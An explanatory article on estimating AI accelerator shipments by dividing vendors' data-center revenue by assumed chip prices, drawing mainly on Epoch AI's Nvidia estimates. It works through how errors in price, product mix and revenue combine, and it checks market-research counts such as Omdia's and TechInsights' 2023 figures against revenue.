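# Estimating AI chip shipments from data-center revenue and assumed prices, and how large the errors are

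## How revenue is turned into a number of chips

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. Nvidia sells more of them than anyone else and calls them GPUs. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon design their own. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but has only occasionally said how many chips it has sold, and most of the others disclose less. Researchers therefore estimate the number by dividing a vendor's chip revenue by the average price they think its customers paid. Both figures must be estimated first, because the reported revenue covers more than chips and the price comes mostly from press reports and analysts' notes.

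### What the count is for

Forecasters mostly use the number of chips to estimate other quantities. They multiply it by a chip's speed to get total computing capacity, or by its power rating to get electricity demand, and they divide it among buyers to see who holds the hardware. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that built its dataset of chip sales to study AI progress and its effects on society, not the industry's finances. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released with the data in January 2026, put the power draw of all the chips it tracked at over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average electricity consumption of New York City. Data centers draw roughly double what their chips do, because of cooling and other overheads. Analysts also use such totals to assess export policy, as the Institute for Progress, a think tank,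 did when it compared the installed computing capacity of Nvidia's last two chip generations in its analysis of whether the United States should let Nvidia's H200 chip into China.

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain total can mislead, so Epoch AI also reports H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPU v7, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure uses theoretical peak speeds, but performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* list a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

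For the first quarter of 2022, for example, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives a median estimate of 147,645 A100s, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, with a 90% interval of 113,423 to 191,482. Those chips draw 59 megawatts at 400 watts each and cost $1.77 billion at an assumed $12,000 each. Each has about 0.315 of an H100's speed, so together they amount to 46,554 H100-equivalents. An error in the count causes an equal percentage error in the power and capacity figures, but a much smaller one in the cost. If the assumed price is too high, the count comes out too low by the same factor, so multiplying the two returns roughly the original revenue.

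The dataset covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and AMD, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon from 2024. It leaves out gaming GPUs, chips for cars, and smaller designers that Epoch AI thinks account for under 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the capacity.

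### The formula

For a given chip in a given period:

**units = revenue × share of that revenue from the chip ÷ average selling price**

Revenue here means what the vendor earned from AI hardware in the period. A chip model's share is the part of that revenue it brought in, and the shares of all the models make up the product mix. The average selling price is a product's revenue, after discounts, divided by the units sold. Calculating it exactly requires the unit count, which is the number being estimated, so anyone without that count has to assume a price.

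List prices are poor substitutes for the prices buyers actually pay. Nvidia launched its DGX A100 server, which holds eight A100s, at a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU. A standalone A100 cost around $10,000 in 2023, according to a CNBC report that Epoch AI cites. The server price includes other parts and excludes any bulk discount. If buyers paid $10,000 per chip, dividing revenue by $25,000 would count only 40% of the chips sold.

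The price also has to cover the same products as the revenue. If the revenue includes some server parts, the divisor should be revenue per chip including those parts, which is higher than the price of a bare chip.

### What Nvidia's data-center revenue contains

Nvidia's "Data Center" line includes all of its mainstream AI chips. Through fiscal 2026 the company split that line into Compute and Networking (it changed its reporting later in 2026, which the section on the quarter to October 2026 takes up). Networking means the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips together. Compute means GPUs, but also ordinary processors (CPUs), some interconnects, AI software, and revenue from DGX Cloud, Nvidia's service for renting out computing time. Epoch AI gives these totals:

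| Nvidia fiscal period | Approximate months | Data-center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Feb 2022 – Jan 2023 | $15.0B | $11.3B | 75% |
| 2024 | Feb 2023 – Jan 2024 | $47.5B | $38.9B | 82% |
| 2025 | Feb 2024 – Jan 2025 | $115.3B | $102.3B | 89% |
| 2026, first three quarters | Feb 2025 – Oct 2025 | $131.4B | $111.0B | 84% |

The last column is calculated by division, except in fiscal 2023, where Epoch AI assumed 75% because it had no explicit networking figure for 2022. The other years agree closely with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results* reports Data Center revenue of $115.186 billion for fiscal 2025, of which $102.196 billion was Compute, so the table is about 0.1% too high for that year, which is negligible. The document also reports revenue of $116.2 billion for a segment called "Compute &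 Networking", which is a separate accounting category and, despite its name, does not equal the Data Center line.

Later reports complete the figures for fiscal 2026. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) gives data-center revenue of $193.7 billion for the full year. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand* quotes the finance chief's figure of $51.3 billion for Compute in the last quarter, which brings Compute for the year to about $162.3 billion.

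Software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion of Compute revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of Compute revenue. Revenue from server parts other than GPUs is harder to separate. Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers and the rest to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around them. One 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own H100 servers at 20% of its data-center revenue, which would put the parts other than GPUs below 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for these parts instead of subtracting them.

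### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends, as Our World in Data explains. Fiscal 2025 ended on January 26, 2025, according to Nvidia (2025), so about eleven of its twelve months fell in 2024. Someone estimating chips sold in calendar 2025 could easily start from the fiscal 2025 Compute revenue of $102 billion instead of the $162 billion for fiscal 2026, which is the closer match.

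The fiscal quarters also do not match calendar quarters, since they end in late April, July, October and January. To produce calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that chips sold at a constant rate within each fiscal period and reassigns them by date. When sales are growing, this places some chips slightly too early, which shifts units between neighboring quarters but barely changes a running total. The A100 row above is flagged as incomplete because the underlying fiscal quarter began on January 31, 2022, and so leaves out nearly all of January.

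### A worked year

Fiscal 2025 is a convenient example because three product groups account for nearly all of its Compute revenue. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H20 is a slower Hopper chip made for China under American export rules. Blackwell is the next generation, which had only begun to ship. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 made up about 13% of sales in this period and cites $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the final quarter. The calculation below assumes that 97% of Compute revenue came from hardware and that each chip sold at the middle of Epoch AI's price range.

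| Chip | Revenue | Assumed price | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12.9B | $12,200 | 1.06 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0B | $37,200 | 0.30 million |
| H100 and H200 | $75.2B (the remainder) | $28,200 | 2.67 million |
| Total | $99.1B | | about 4.0 million |

The H20 brought in 13% of the revenue but made up 26% of the chips, because it was cheaper than the average chip. Epoch AI's model works quarter by quarter and treats each price as a range, so its figures will differ somewhat from this rough calculation. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two from bottom to top.

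### Ceilings and floors

An argument often needs only a bound on the number of chips, which requires much less knowledge than a best guess. A ceiling is enough to test whether a claimed number is possible. Dividing all data-center revenue, including networking, by the lowest plausible price gives the ceiling. Dividing a cautiously low estimate of chip revenue by the highest plausible price gives a floor.

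The lowest price estimate for fiscal 2025 was about $10,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the H20. Dividing data-center revenue of $115.2 billion by that price gives an upper bound of 11.5 million chips. Dividing 95% of Compute revenue, or $97.1 billion, by $42,000, the top of the range for Blackwell systems, gives a lower bound of 2.3 million. The upper bound is five times the lower one, mostly because it is calculated as if every chip were an H20.

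Pricing the H20 separately from other chips narrows the range considerably. The cheapest H100s reportedly sold for about $20,000 in 2024. If 13% of Compute revenue came from H20s at $10,000 and all other data-center revenue came from chips at $20,000, the upper limit falls to 6.4 million chips. The same split with H20s at $15,000 raises the lower limit to 2.9 million. But these limits depend on the 13% share, which is itself an estimate, and if the H20's share was larger, the true number could be above the new upper limit. The ends of a 90% interval are even weaker limits, because the estimator assigns a 10% chance that the true number lies outside them.

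Rough assumptions can be good enough for an upper bound. In a 2023 online forum discussion, a commenter wanted an upper bound on the dollar value of all AI GPU sales over the previous ten years, with older sales counted for less because a dollar then bought less computing power. The commenter started with Nvidia's latest quarterly data-center revenue, $4.28 billion, and treated all of it as AI GPU sales. They then worked back through 40 quarters, assuming that revenue had grown by 4.95% a quarter and computing power per dollar by 7%. They deliberately assumed slow revenue growth, which overstated past sales. The total was $56.4 billion, or about $70 billion after dividing by an 80% market share for Nvidia, and the commenter set the upper bound at $75 billion.

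Another participant redid the sum and got $35.4 billion, which is correct, and the first commenter agreed that the original was probably wrong. Adjusting for market share raises the figure to about $44 billion. The mistake had inflated the central sum by nearly 60%, but the cap still held because it was an upper limit and the error had only made it too high. The commenter never calculated a number of chips, which would have required a lowest price for each generation.

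### Made, sold, delivered and running

A chip passes through several stages, and revenue measures only one of them. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips, finishes a chip some time before the vendor ships it. The vendor then records revenue under its accounting rules. After delivery, the buyer still has to install the chip and find power for it. Epoch AI points out that the hardware sits in a warehouse if the grid cannot supply enough power.

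Epoch AI aims to count chips that vendors have delivered ready for installation, whether or not they are online, but the stage it measures depends on the evidence available. Its Google figures reflect chips manufactured, while its AMD figures reflect chips produced and sold. A count based on revenue can also miss a new generation of chips. In autumn 2026 Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but Epoch AI noted that the company had recognized no Rubin sales in its quarter to July.

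Epoch AI does not subtract failed or retired chips from the running total, so the total also differs from the number of chips in service. It expects the difference to be small, because a typical chip probably lasts three to six years and most of the stock is recent.

### Counts that do not start from revenue

Several other kinds of evidence give a number more directly, and the later sections set them against the revenue-based estimates.

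- **Company statements.** Nvidia's chief executive gave totals for Hopper and Blackwell in late 2025, and Cambricon publishes its unit sales in its annual report.
- **Market-research trackers.** Firms such as Omdia and IDC estimate shipments by vendor, often without publishing the model behind the figure.
- **Component supply.** Analysts work forward from the silicon, memory and packaging capacity that a chip needs, a method that returns with Amazon's Trainium2.
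- **Surveys of data centers.** Researchers combine satellite images with company announcements to estimate what individual sites hold; Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its survey had reached 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity by September 2026.

Because each method counts chips at a different stage, a survey of working data centers should give a lower total than a count based on revenue, even when both are accurate. A count based on packaging capacity should give a higher total than the revenue count.

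## How errors in price and product mix change the count

Because the formula divides by price, assuming twice the true price halves the count, and assuming half the true price doubles it. An error in revenue, or in the chip's share of it, causes the same percentage error in the count, so overstating either by 10% overstates the count by 10%.

Errors in price and count are simpler to describe as factors than as percentages. If the assumed price is too high by a factor of 1.2, the count is too low by the same factor, and vice versa. In percentages, a price that is 20% too high makes the count 17% too low, but a price that is 20% too low makes it 25% too high.

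### Combining several errors

An estimate usually has several uncertain inputs. Suppose the price could be off by a factor of 1.18, and the chip's share of revenue and the hardware part of that revenue could each be off by a factor of 1.10. If all three errors changed the count in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 1.18 × 1.10 × 1.10 ≈ 1.43. But independent errors rarely all go in the same direction, so they often partly cancel.

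Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log of the count equals the log of revenue, plus the logs of the two shares, minus the log of the price. When errors are independent their variances add, and the minus sign makes no difference because a variance is a square. So if each factor k marks out an interval of the same probability, say 90%, the combined factor K is:

**K = exp(√((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)² + …))**

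For the example, the squared logs are 0.0274, 0.0091 and 0.0091. They add up to 0.0456, whose square root is 0.2135, and exp(0.2135) is about 1.24.

The price assumption contributes the most error to the chip count. Knowing the price exactly would reduce the combined error factor from 1.24 to 1.14, while knowing one of the other inputs exactly would reduce it only to 1.21. Limited research time is therefore best spent on improving the price estimate.

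The rule is exact when every input has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. Slob (1994) pointed out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* that a desk calculator is enough for such cases. The rule also assumes that the errors are independent. For example, Epoch AI estimated the price of the B300, the later of Nvidia's two main Blackwell chips, by adding a premium of 10% to 20% to its range for the earlier B200, $33,000 to $42,000. Assuming no correlation between the B200 price and the premium, it got $38,000 to $49,000, almost exactly what the rule gives. If a high B200 price always went with a high premium, the range would be $36,300 to $50,400.

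### Averaging prices across products

Analysts generally estimate each product's share of revenue rather than its share of units, which affects how they should average prices. Suppose a vendor earns $7.2 billion, half from $12,000 chips and half from $36,000 chips. It sold $3.6 billion ÷ $12,000 = 300,000 of the cheaper chips and 100,000 of the more expensive ones, so the effective price is $7.2 billion ÷ 400,000 = $18,000. Dividing revenue by the plain average of the two prices, $24,000, would give only 300,000 chips, which is 25% too few.

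The correct average for revenue shares is the harmonic mean. With shares s and prices p:

**effective price = 1 ÷ (s₁/p₁ + s₂/p₂ + …)**

A dollar buys three times as many $12,000 chips as $36,000 chips, so when revenue is split equally between them, the cheaper chips make up three-quarters of the units. Weighting the prices by units gives the same $18,000 average (0.75 × $12,000 + 0.25 × $36,000). The plain average of $24,000 would be right only if each chip made up half of the units.

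The harmonic mean is never above the plain average, so dividing revenue by the plain average makes the count too low whenever the prices differ. The error grows as the prices get further apart. With chips at $28,000 and $37,000 and the revenue split evenly between them, the count would be only 2% too low.

An error in the product mix changes the count little when the products cost about the same. If the $12,000 chip actually brought in 60% of the revenue instead of 50%, the count rises from 400,000 to 440,000, an increase of 10%. With prices of $28,000 and $37,000, the same error raises the count by about 3%.

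### Averaging over possible prices

When a product's price is uncertain, dividing revenue by the average price gives a lower count than averaging the counts at each possible price. Suppose revenue is $12 billion and the price is equally likely to be $20,000 or $40,000. The count is then either 600,000 or 300,000 chips, which average 450,000, but the count at the average price of $30,000 is 400,000. The two results differ because a $10,000 fall from $30,000 adds 200,000 chips, while a $10,000 rise removes only 100,000.

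Using the median price avoids this. The price is equally likely to be above or below its median, so the count is equally likely to be below or above revenue divided by that median. Epoch AI generally sets each chip's central price at the geometric mean of the ends of its price range, which is the median of a log-normal distribution with those ends as its 5th and 95th percentiles. For a range of $20,000 to $40,000, the geometric mean is √(20,000 × 40,000), or about $28,300, which gives 424,000 chips.

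The gap between the mean and median of a lognormal estimate grows quickly with the uncertainty. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring give the formulas in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, written for engineers who estimate failure rates. If µ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, the median is exp(µ), the mean is exp(µ + σ²/2), and the 90% interval runs from the median divided by exp(1.645σ) to the median multiplied by it. The mean is 3% above the median when that factor is 1.5 (σ of about 0.25), and 25% above when it is 3. Britton and colleagues advise holding the median fixed when widening an interval, because otherwise the central estimate moves too.

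### Nvidia's fiscal 2025, calculated twice

The crude calculation for Nvidia's fiscal 2025 divides all $115.3 billion of data-center revenue by one price. That gives 5.8 million chips at $20,000 each, or 2.9 million at $40,000.

The refined calculation applies Epoch AI's revenue shares and prices for each chip family to $102.3 billion of Compute revenue. In the worked year above, this gave about 4.0 million chips. To show what each refinement does, this section starts with the crude method at $28,200 per chip, the middle of Epoch AI's 2024 range for the H100 and H200, and makes one change at a time.

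| Step | Count | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Divide all data-center revenue by $28,200 | 4.09 million | |
| Remove networking, leaving $102.3B | 3.63 million | −11% |
| Count 97% of that as hardware, or $99.2B | 3.52 million | −3% |
| Price the H20's 13% share at $12,200 | 4.12 million | +17% |
| Price $11B of Blackwell at $37,200 | 4.02 million | −2% |

Giving the H20 its own price changes the estimate most. It happens to offset the removal of networking and software revenue, so the crude method at $28,200 per chip comes within 2% of the refined one. The two changes would not have offset each other in a year when Nvidia sold no cheap chips to China. Splitting the revenue correctly but then using a plain revenue-weighted average of the three prices, about $27,100, would give 3.66 million chips, 9% too low.

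In the crude version, raising the single assumed price from $20,000 to $40,000 halved the count, a larger effect than any of these steps has. Using a separate price for each chip family narrows the range a great deal. The next table changes one input of the refined calculation at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The ranges are Epoch AI's, except for the H20's share of revenue, which is varied by an illustrative three percentage points either way.

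| Input | Range | Resulting count |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 price | $25,000 to $32,000 | 4.37 to 3.71 million |
| H20 price | $10,000 to $15,000 | 4.26 to 3.83 million |
| H20 share of hardware revenue | 10% to 16% | 3.89 to 4.16 million |
| Hardware share of Compute revenue | 95% to 99% | 3.94 to 4.11 million |
| Blackwell price | $33,000 to $42,000 | 4.06 to 3.99 million |

The assumed price of the H100 and H200 affects the count most because those chips brought in three-quarters of the revenue. The H20 price comes second despite the chip's small share of revenue, because the chip was cheap and its price range was wide relative to its price. The Blackwell price hardly affects the count for the year studied, though it would matter in the following year.

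The total is a sum over chip families, so the formula for multiplied factors does not apply to it directly. If the five errors are independent, we can instead combine the changes in units by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a range of about 3.6 to 4.5 million. The count would be 4.6 million if all three prices were at the bottom of their ranges and 3.5 million if all were at the top.

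The refined version estimates 2.67 million H100s and H200s, close to Epoch AI's figure of about 2.7 million Hopper sales for 2024. The agreement is a check on the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that either number is right, because both use the same revenue and prices.

An error in the product mix that barely changes the chip count can still matter for computing capacity. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the H100 to Blackwell reduces the count by about 8,600 chips, or 0.2%. Epoch AI's estimate for one Texas data center equates 100,000 Blackwell chips with about 250,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At that ratio, $1 billion buys about 67,000 H100-equivalents if spent on Blackwell chips, compared with 35,000 if spent on H100s.

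### Monte Carlo estimation

Epoch AI calculates its intervals by Monte Carlo simulation. It assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as the hardware share of revenue, the product mix or the price of each chip. A program draws one random value from each distribution, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the median estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. Epoch AI used 10,000 draws to estimate how many GPUs the cloud company CoreWeave owns.

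Unlike the simple formula, a simulation can account for the fact that the shares in a product mix must add up to 100%, so if one rises, another must fall. Epoch AI's Google model does this by drawing the shares separately and then rescaling them to total 100%. Simulation also makes it easy to combine several chips, each with its own price distribution, even though a sum of log-normal quantities is not itself log-normal.

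Epoch AI draws prices from log-normal distributions, which never produce a negative price and make a price above twice the median as likely as one below half the median. They also suit a quantity that results from multiplying many influences, because a product of independent random variables tends toward a log-normal distribution under fairly broad conditions, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Lognormal Distribution*. The model used log-normal prices for Nvidia from early on. In January 2026 Epoch AI switched AMD's prices from a uniform distribution to a log-normal one, and Google's from a normal distribution. It found that this made little difference to the medians or the intervals, so the choice of distribution matters less than the choice of range.

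Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its intervals as a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median, but the interval for A100s in the first quarter of 2022 is narrower, at about 1.3. Epoch AI's price range for the A100, $10,000 to $15,000, is a factor of 1.22 either way. If that is a 90% interval, the rule for combining errors implies that all other sources of error contribute a factor of about 1.18, so price accounts for about 60% of the variance.

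More draws make the ends of an interval more stable, but they do not make the interval narrower or more accurate. Its width comes from the ranges the researchers put in, and people tend to make these ranges too narrow. Britton and colleagues warn that experts asked for 5th and 95th percentiles often give something closer to the 25th and 75th.

Epoch AI's price range for the B200 may be too narrow. Epoch AI considered $35,000 to $40,000 a reasonable middle-50% interval, then widened it to $33,000 to $42,000 in what it called a "somewhat unprincipled" way. A log-normal distribution with a middle 50% of $35,000 to $40,000 has a 90% interval of about $31,800 to $44,000, so the widened range is probably still slightly too narrow for a 90% interval.

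### Random errors and persistent bias

Errors that vary from quarter to quarter partly cancel when several quarters are added together. For example, an analyst may attribute too much of one quarter's revenue to the H100 and too little of the next quarter's. An error that repeats every quarter remains in the total. If the assumed price is always 10% too high, each quarter's count is about 9% too low, and so is the total.

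The table below shows how the two kinds of error affect the total for several quarters of equal size. Each quarter has an independent error with a 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The last column adds an unknown price bias that is the same in every quarter, with an interval of a factor of 1.15 in either direction.

| Quarters added | Random error only | With a shared price bias |
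|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.11 | 1.19 |

For a single quarter the bias hardly matters, because the random error is much larger. Over four years the bias is the larger of the two, and adding more quarters would never bring the combined error factor below 1.15. A simulation reproduces this only if it uses the same price error in every quarter of a given run. Drawing a new price error for each quarter would treat the bias as random and make the interval for the total too narrow.

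Quarterly figures are less certain than annual ones for other reasons too, such as the conversion of fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. Epoch AI says the same of its estimates of how many silicon wafers and how much memory go into AI chips. Those estimates are based on the chip counts, so any error in the counts carries over.

A reseller's price that is higher than what large buyers pay can persistently bias the count, as can a bare-chip price applied to revenue that includes server parts, or a programming mistake. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its Nvidia code had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the counts too low. Correcting the mistake raised its estimate of H100 and H200 sales above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the cumulative total ended up close to its original value.

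Running more simulations would not have revealed that the prices in the code were wrong, because every draw used them. The disclosed count gave Epoch AI a figure from outside the model to compare with its estimate. But Epoch AI then adjusted its prices to fit that count, so the match is not a fully independent test of the adjusted prices.

### Levels and growth rates

If the assumed price is wrong by the same percentage every year, the estimated growth rate of chip sales is still correct. Suppose a vendor's revenue rises from $50 billion to $100 billion and the true price is $25,000 in both years, so it sells 2 million chips and then 4 million. An analyst who assumes a price of $30,000 gets 1.67 million and 3.33 million. Both counts are 17% too low, but the analyst still correctly finds that sales doubled.

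If the bias changes over time, it does not cancel out of the growth estimate. Suppose the true price fell from $30,000 to $25,000 while the analyst kept using $30,000. If the true count rose 2.4-fold, from 1.67 million to 4 million, the analyst's estimate would only double. The reverse could happen with Hopper chips. Epoch AI's central price for the H100 and H200 drops from about $28,200 in 2024 to $25,600 in 2025. If the average price stayed flat, perhaps because more buyers chose the more expensive H200, Epoch AI's method would overstate the growth in units between those years by about 10%.

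Even a constant bias can distort the estimated growth of total sales if it affects only some of the chips. Suppose chip A's sales go from 100,000 to 300,000 while chip B's stay at 100,000, doubling combined sales. If the assumed price of A is 20% too high in both years, the estimates for A are 83,000 and 250,000, and combined sales appear to grow by a factor of only 1.91. A bias that affects only one vendor also distorts market shares.

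According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold. If all the assumed prices were 20% too high throughout, both rates would stay the same. Errors that drifted by 10% a year would change the 2.5 to between about 2.3 and 2.8, far too little to explain the drop from six.

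Smaller changes in growth are harder to establish. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. If the errors in assumed prices shifted modestly over time, they could produce or hide a change of that size.

### Discounts for large customers

Prices also differ between buyers, which affects estimates of how many chips each buyer owns. Nvidia's largest customers, the hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), account for around half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI cites reports from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, that hyperscalers pay about 5% to 10% less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than smaller AI cloud companies do.

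A buyer with a discount gets more chips for each dollar, so its share of the chips is larger than its share of the spending. Suppose hyperscalers spend $50 billion at $27,000 per chip, and all other buyers together spend $50 billion at $30,000 per chip. The hyperscalers get 1.85 million chips and the others get 1.67 million, so the hyperscalers get 52.6% of the chips for half of the spending.

Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying each hyperscaler's share by a factor. If d is the discount and h is the hyperscalers' share of the market, the average price is the full price times (1 − hd), and a hyperscaler pays the full price times (1 − d). The ratio of the two is the factor:

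**(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)**

With h at 50%, the factor is about 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount. This derivation uses a plain average of the two prices, which is correct only if h is a share of chips, but the 50% is a share of revenue. A revenue share requires a harmonic average, which makes the factor 1 ÷ (1 − d(1 − h)). For a 10% discount, that gives 1.053 instead of 1.056, a negligible difference.

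The discount also makes the total too low if the assumed price comes only from smaller customers. Dividing the full $100 billion by their $30,000 price gives 3.33 million chips instead of 3.52 million, about 5% too few. This bias would persist, and it would grow if hyperscalers made up more of the market.

All of this assumes that every customer buys the same mix of products. American hyperscalers have no reason to buy the H20, which made up about a quarter of Nvidia's chips in fiscal 2025. If hyperscalers accounted for half of that year's hardware revenue and bought only H100, H200 and Blackwell chips, at the average price for those chips, they got about 42% of all the chips Nvidia sold. A 10% discount would raise that to about 44%, still below their 50% share of spending. To avoid this distortion, Epoch AI excludes the chips made for China before dividing the rest among the hyperscalers.

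## Nvidia's 2023 shipments: market researchers' counts against revenue

The chip counts that circulated in 2023 came from market-research firms, which track shipments and sell the results to subscribers. Journalists compared Omdia's count with Nvidia's revenue and concluded that the two agreed. TechInsights, another such firm, later published a full-year count. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by that count gives an average price below $10,000, far less than an H100 cost.

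### Omdia's estimate of half a million

Nvidia (2023) reported data-center revenue of $14.51 billion for the quarter that ended on October 29, 2023, up 41% from the previous quarter. In *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*, the Omdia analysts Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis wrote that this revenue matched their expectations and indicated that Nvidia had shipped "nearly half a million H100 and A100 GPUs". They predicted shipments of more than half a million for the next quarter.

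Omdia's count therefore covered two chip models, the H100 and the A100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* names only the H100 in its headline but both in its text. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* attributes all 500,000 to the H100. The mix affects any comparison with revenue because an A100 cost less than half as much as an H100.

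Galabov and colleagues did not publish their calculation, but they evidently already had a forecast and treated the revenue as confirming it. A year later the NZ Herald, in an article on Omdia's 2024 estimates, listed the firm's inputs as companies' disclosed capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain intelligence. Estimating the number of chips from capital spending requires an assumed price, just as estimating it from revenue does.

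*Nvidia now plays kingmaker in the server court, says Omdia* (2024) gives Omdia's price for the H100, about $21,000 by early 2024, and its estimate of Nvidia's data-center GPU revenue in the last calendar quarter of 2023, $13.7 billion. Dividing the revenue by the price gives about 650,000 chips, or more if some were cheaper than an H100. That is consistent with Omdia's forecast of more than half a million, but only because the forecast had no upper limit.

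For the previous quarter, Omdia announced that Nvidia had shipped 900 tons of H100s, which at just over 3 kilograms each made more than 300,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter* gives a lower average weight, about 1.84 kilograms. Omdia had calculated the tonnage from its own estimate of the number shipped, so a lower weight per chip would reduce the tonnage without changing the count. Dividing the 900 tons by 1.84 kilograms, which gives 490,000 chips, wrongly treats the tonnage as a measurement.

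Revenue is a more useful test of Omdia's earlier estimate. At $30,000 each, 300,000 H100s would have brought in $9 billion of the quarter's $10.3 billion of data-center revenue. The remaining $1.3 billion is about Nvidia's average quarterly networking revenue in that half-year, which leaves almost nothing for the A100s and other cards it was still selling. Either H100s sold for clearly less than $30,000 on average or Omdia's count was too high.

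### The comparison with revenue

PC Gamer checked the 500,000 figure by multiplying it by the H100 prices quoted at the time, $20,000 to $40,000. That gives $10 billion to $20 billion. The reported revenue of $14.5 billion falls near the middle of that range, and the article concluded that the figures were consistent.

A check like this is only as good as its ability to catch a wrong number. Dividing $14.5 billion by each end of the price range shows which counts would have passed:

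| Revenue used | Count at $40,000 | Count at $20,000 | Price implied by 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data-center revenue, $14.5B | 363,000 | 725,000 | $29,000 |
| Compute revenue only, $11.9B | 298,000 | 595,000 | $23,800 |

The article's conclusion would have been the same if Omdia had estimated 400,000 or 700,000 chips. The comparison rules out a million chips, and it would have exposed a tenfold error in Omdia's estimate.

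Removing networking revenue lowers the range by 18%. The count of 500,000 still falls within it, but nearer the top. The comparison is still slightly off because the price range is for H100s, while the count includes A100s, which sold for roughly $10,000 to $15,000.

Epoch AI's later model gives a figure lower than 500,000. *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* includes a table of quarterly sales, generated in January 2026, that lists about 400,000 Nvidia chips for July to September 2023: 260,000 H100s, 57,000 H800s, 55,000 A100s and 28,000 A800s (the H800 and A800 were versions for China that complied with the export rules of the time). Adjusting the table from calendar quarters to Nvidia's fiscal quarter gives about 425,000. An analyst would need to know the average price to within about 8% to distinguish that from 500,000, whereas the press check allowed 41% either way.

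### Who bought the chips

Omdia also estimated purchases by customer. Tom's Hardware reported 150,000 H100s each for Meta and Microsoft, and 50,000 each for Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent. PC Gamer also reported 15,000 for Tesla and said the Google and Amazon figures covered a single quarter.

The seven companies' figures cannot all be one quarter's purchases, because they add up to 515,000 chips, more than Omdia's count for all customers, which also includes A100s. Two other reports of the same Omdia update give the end of 2023 instead. SiliconANGLE's *Demand for AI sparks increase in data center server spending* (2023) says that Microsoft and Meta were each expected to receive more than 150,000 H100s by then, and TechSpot's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing* gives the same date. The figures make sense as totals for the year. Epoch AI's table has about 1 million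 H100s and H800s for 2023, so the seven companies would have bought around half of them.

The customer figures cover more than the H100, since they include Tencent and American rules barred that chip from China. The Information, which published Omdia's customer chart, labels the chips as H100s and H800s. It showed the chart to chip experts and AI practitioners, who thought it looked "directionally accurate". Their judgment supports the ranking, with Microsoft and Meta well ahead of the rest, but is weak evidence of whether either company received 150,000 chips or 120,000.

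Misreading the period causes a much larger error than uncertainty about prices does. A reader who took Omdia's annual estimate of 150,000 H100s for Microsoft as a quarterly figure would count 600,000 a year, four times what Omdia estimated.

### TechInsights' count of 3.76 million

In 2024 TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that Nvidia had shipped 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* reports that this was 42% more than in 2022, and that all vendors together shipped 3.85 million. The figure reached the press through the trade publication HPCwire, but TechInsights also gave it directly to CRN, whose *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* gives it as 3.8 million.

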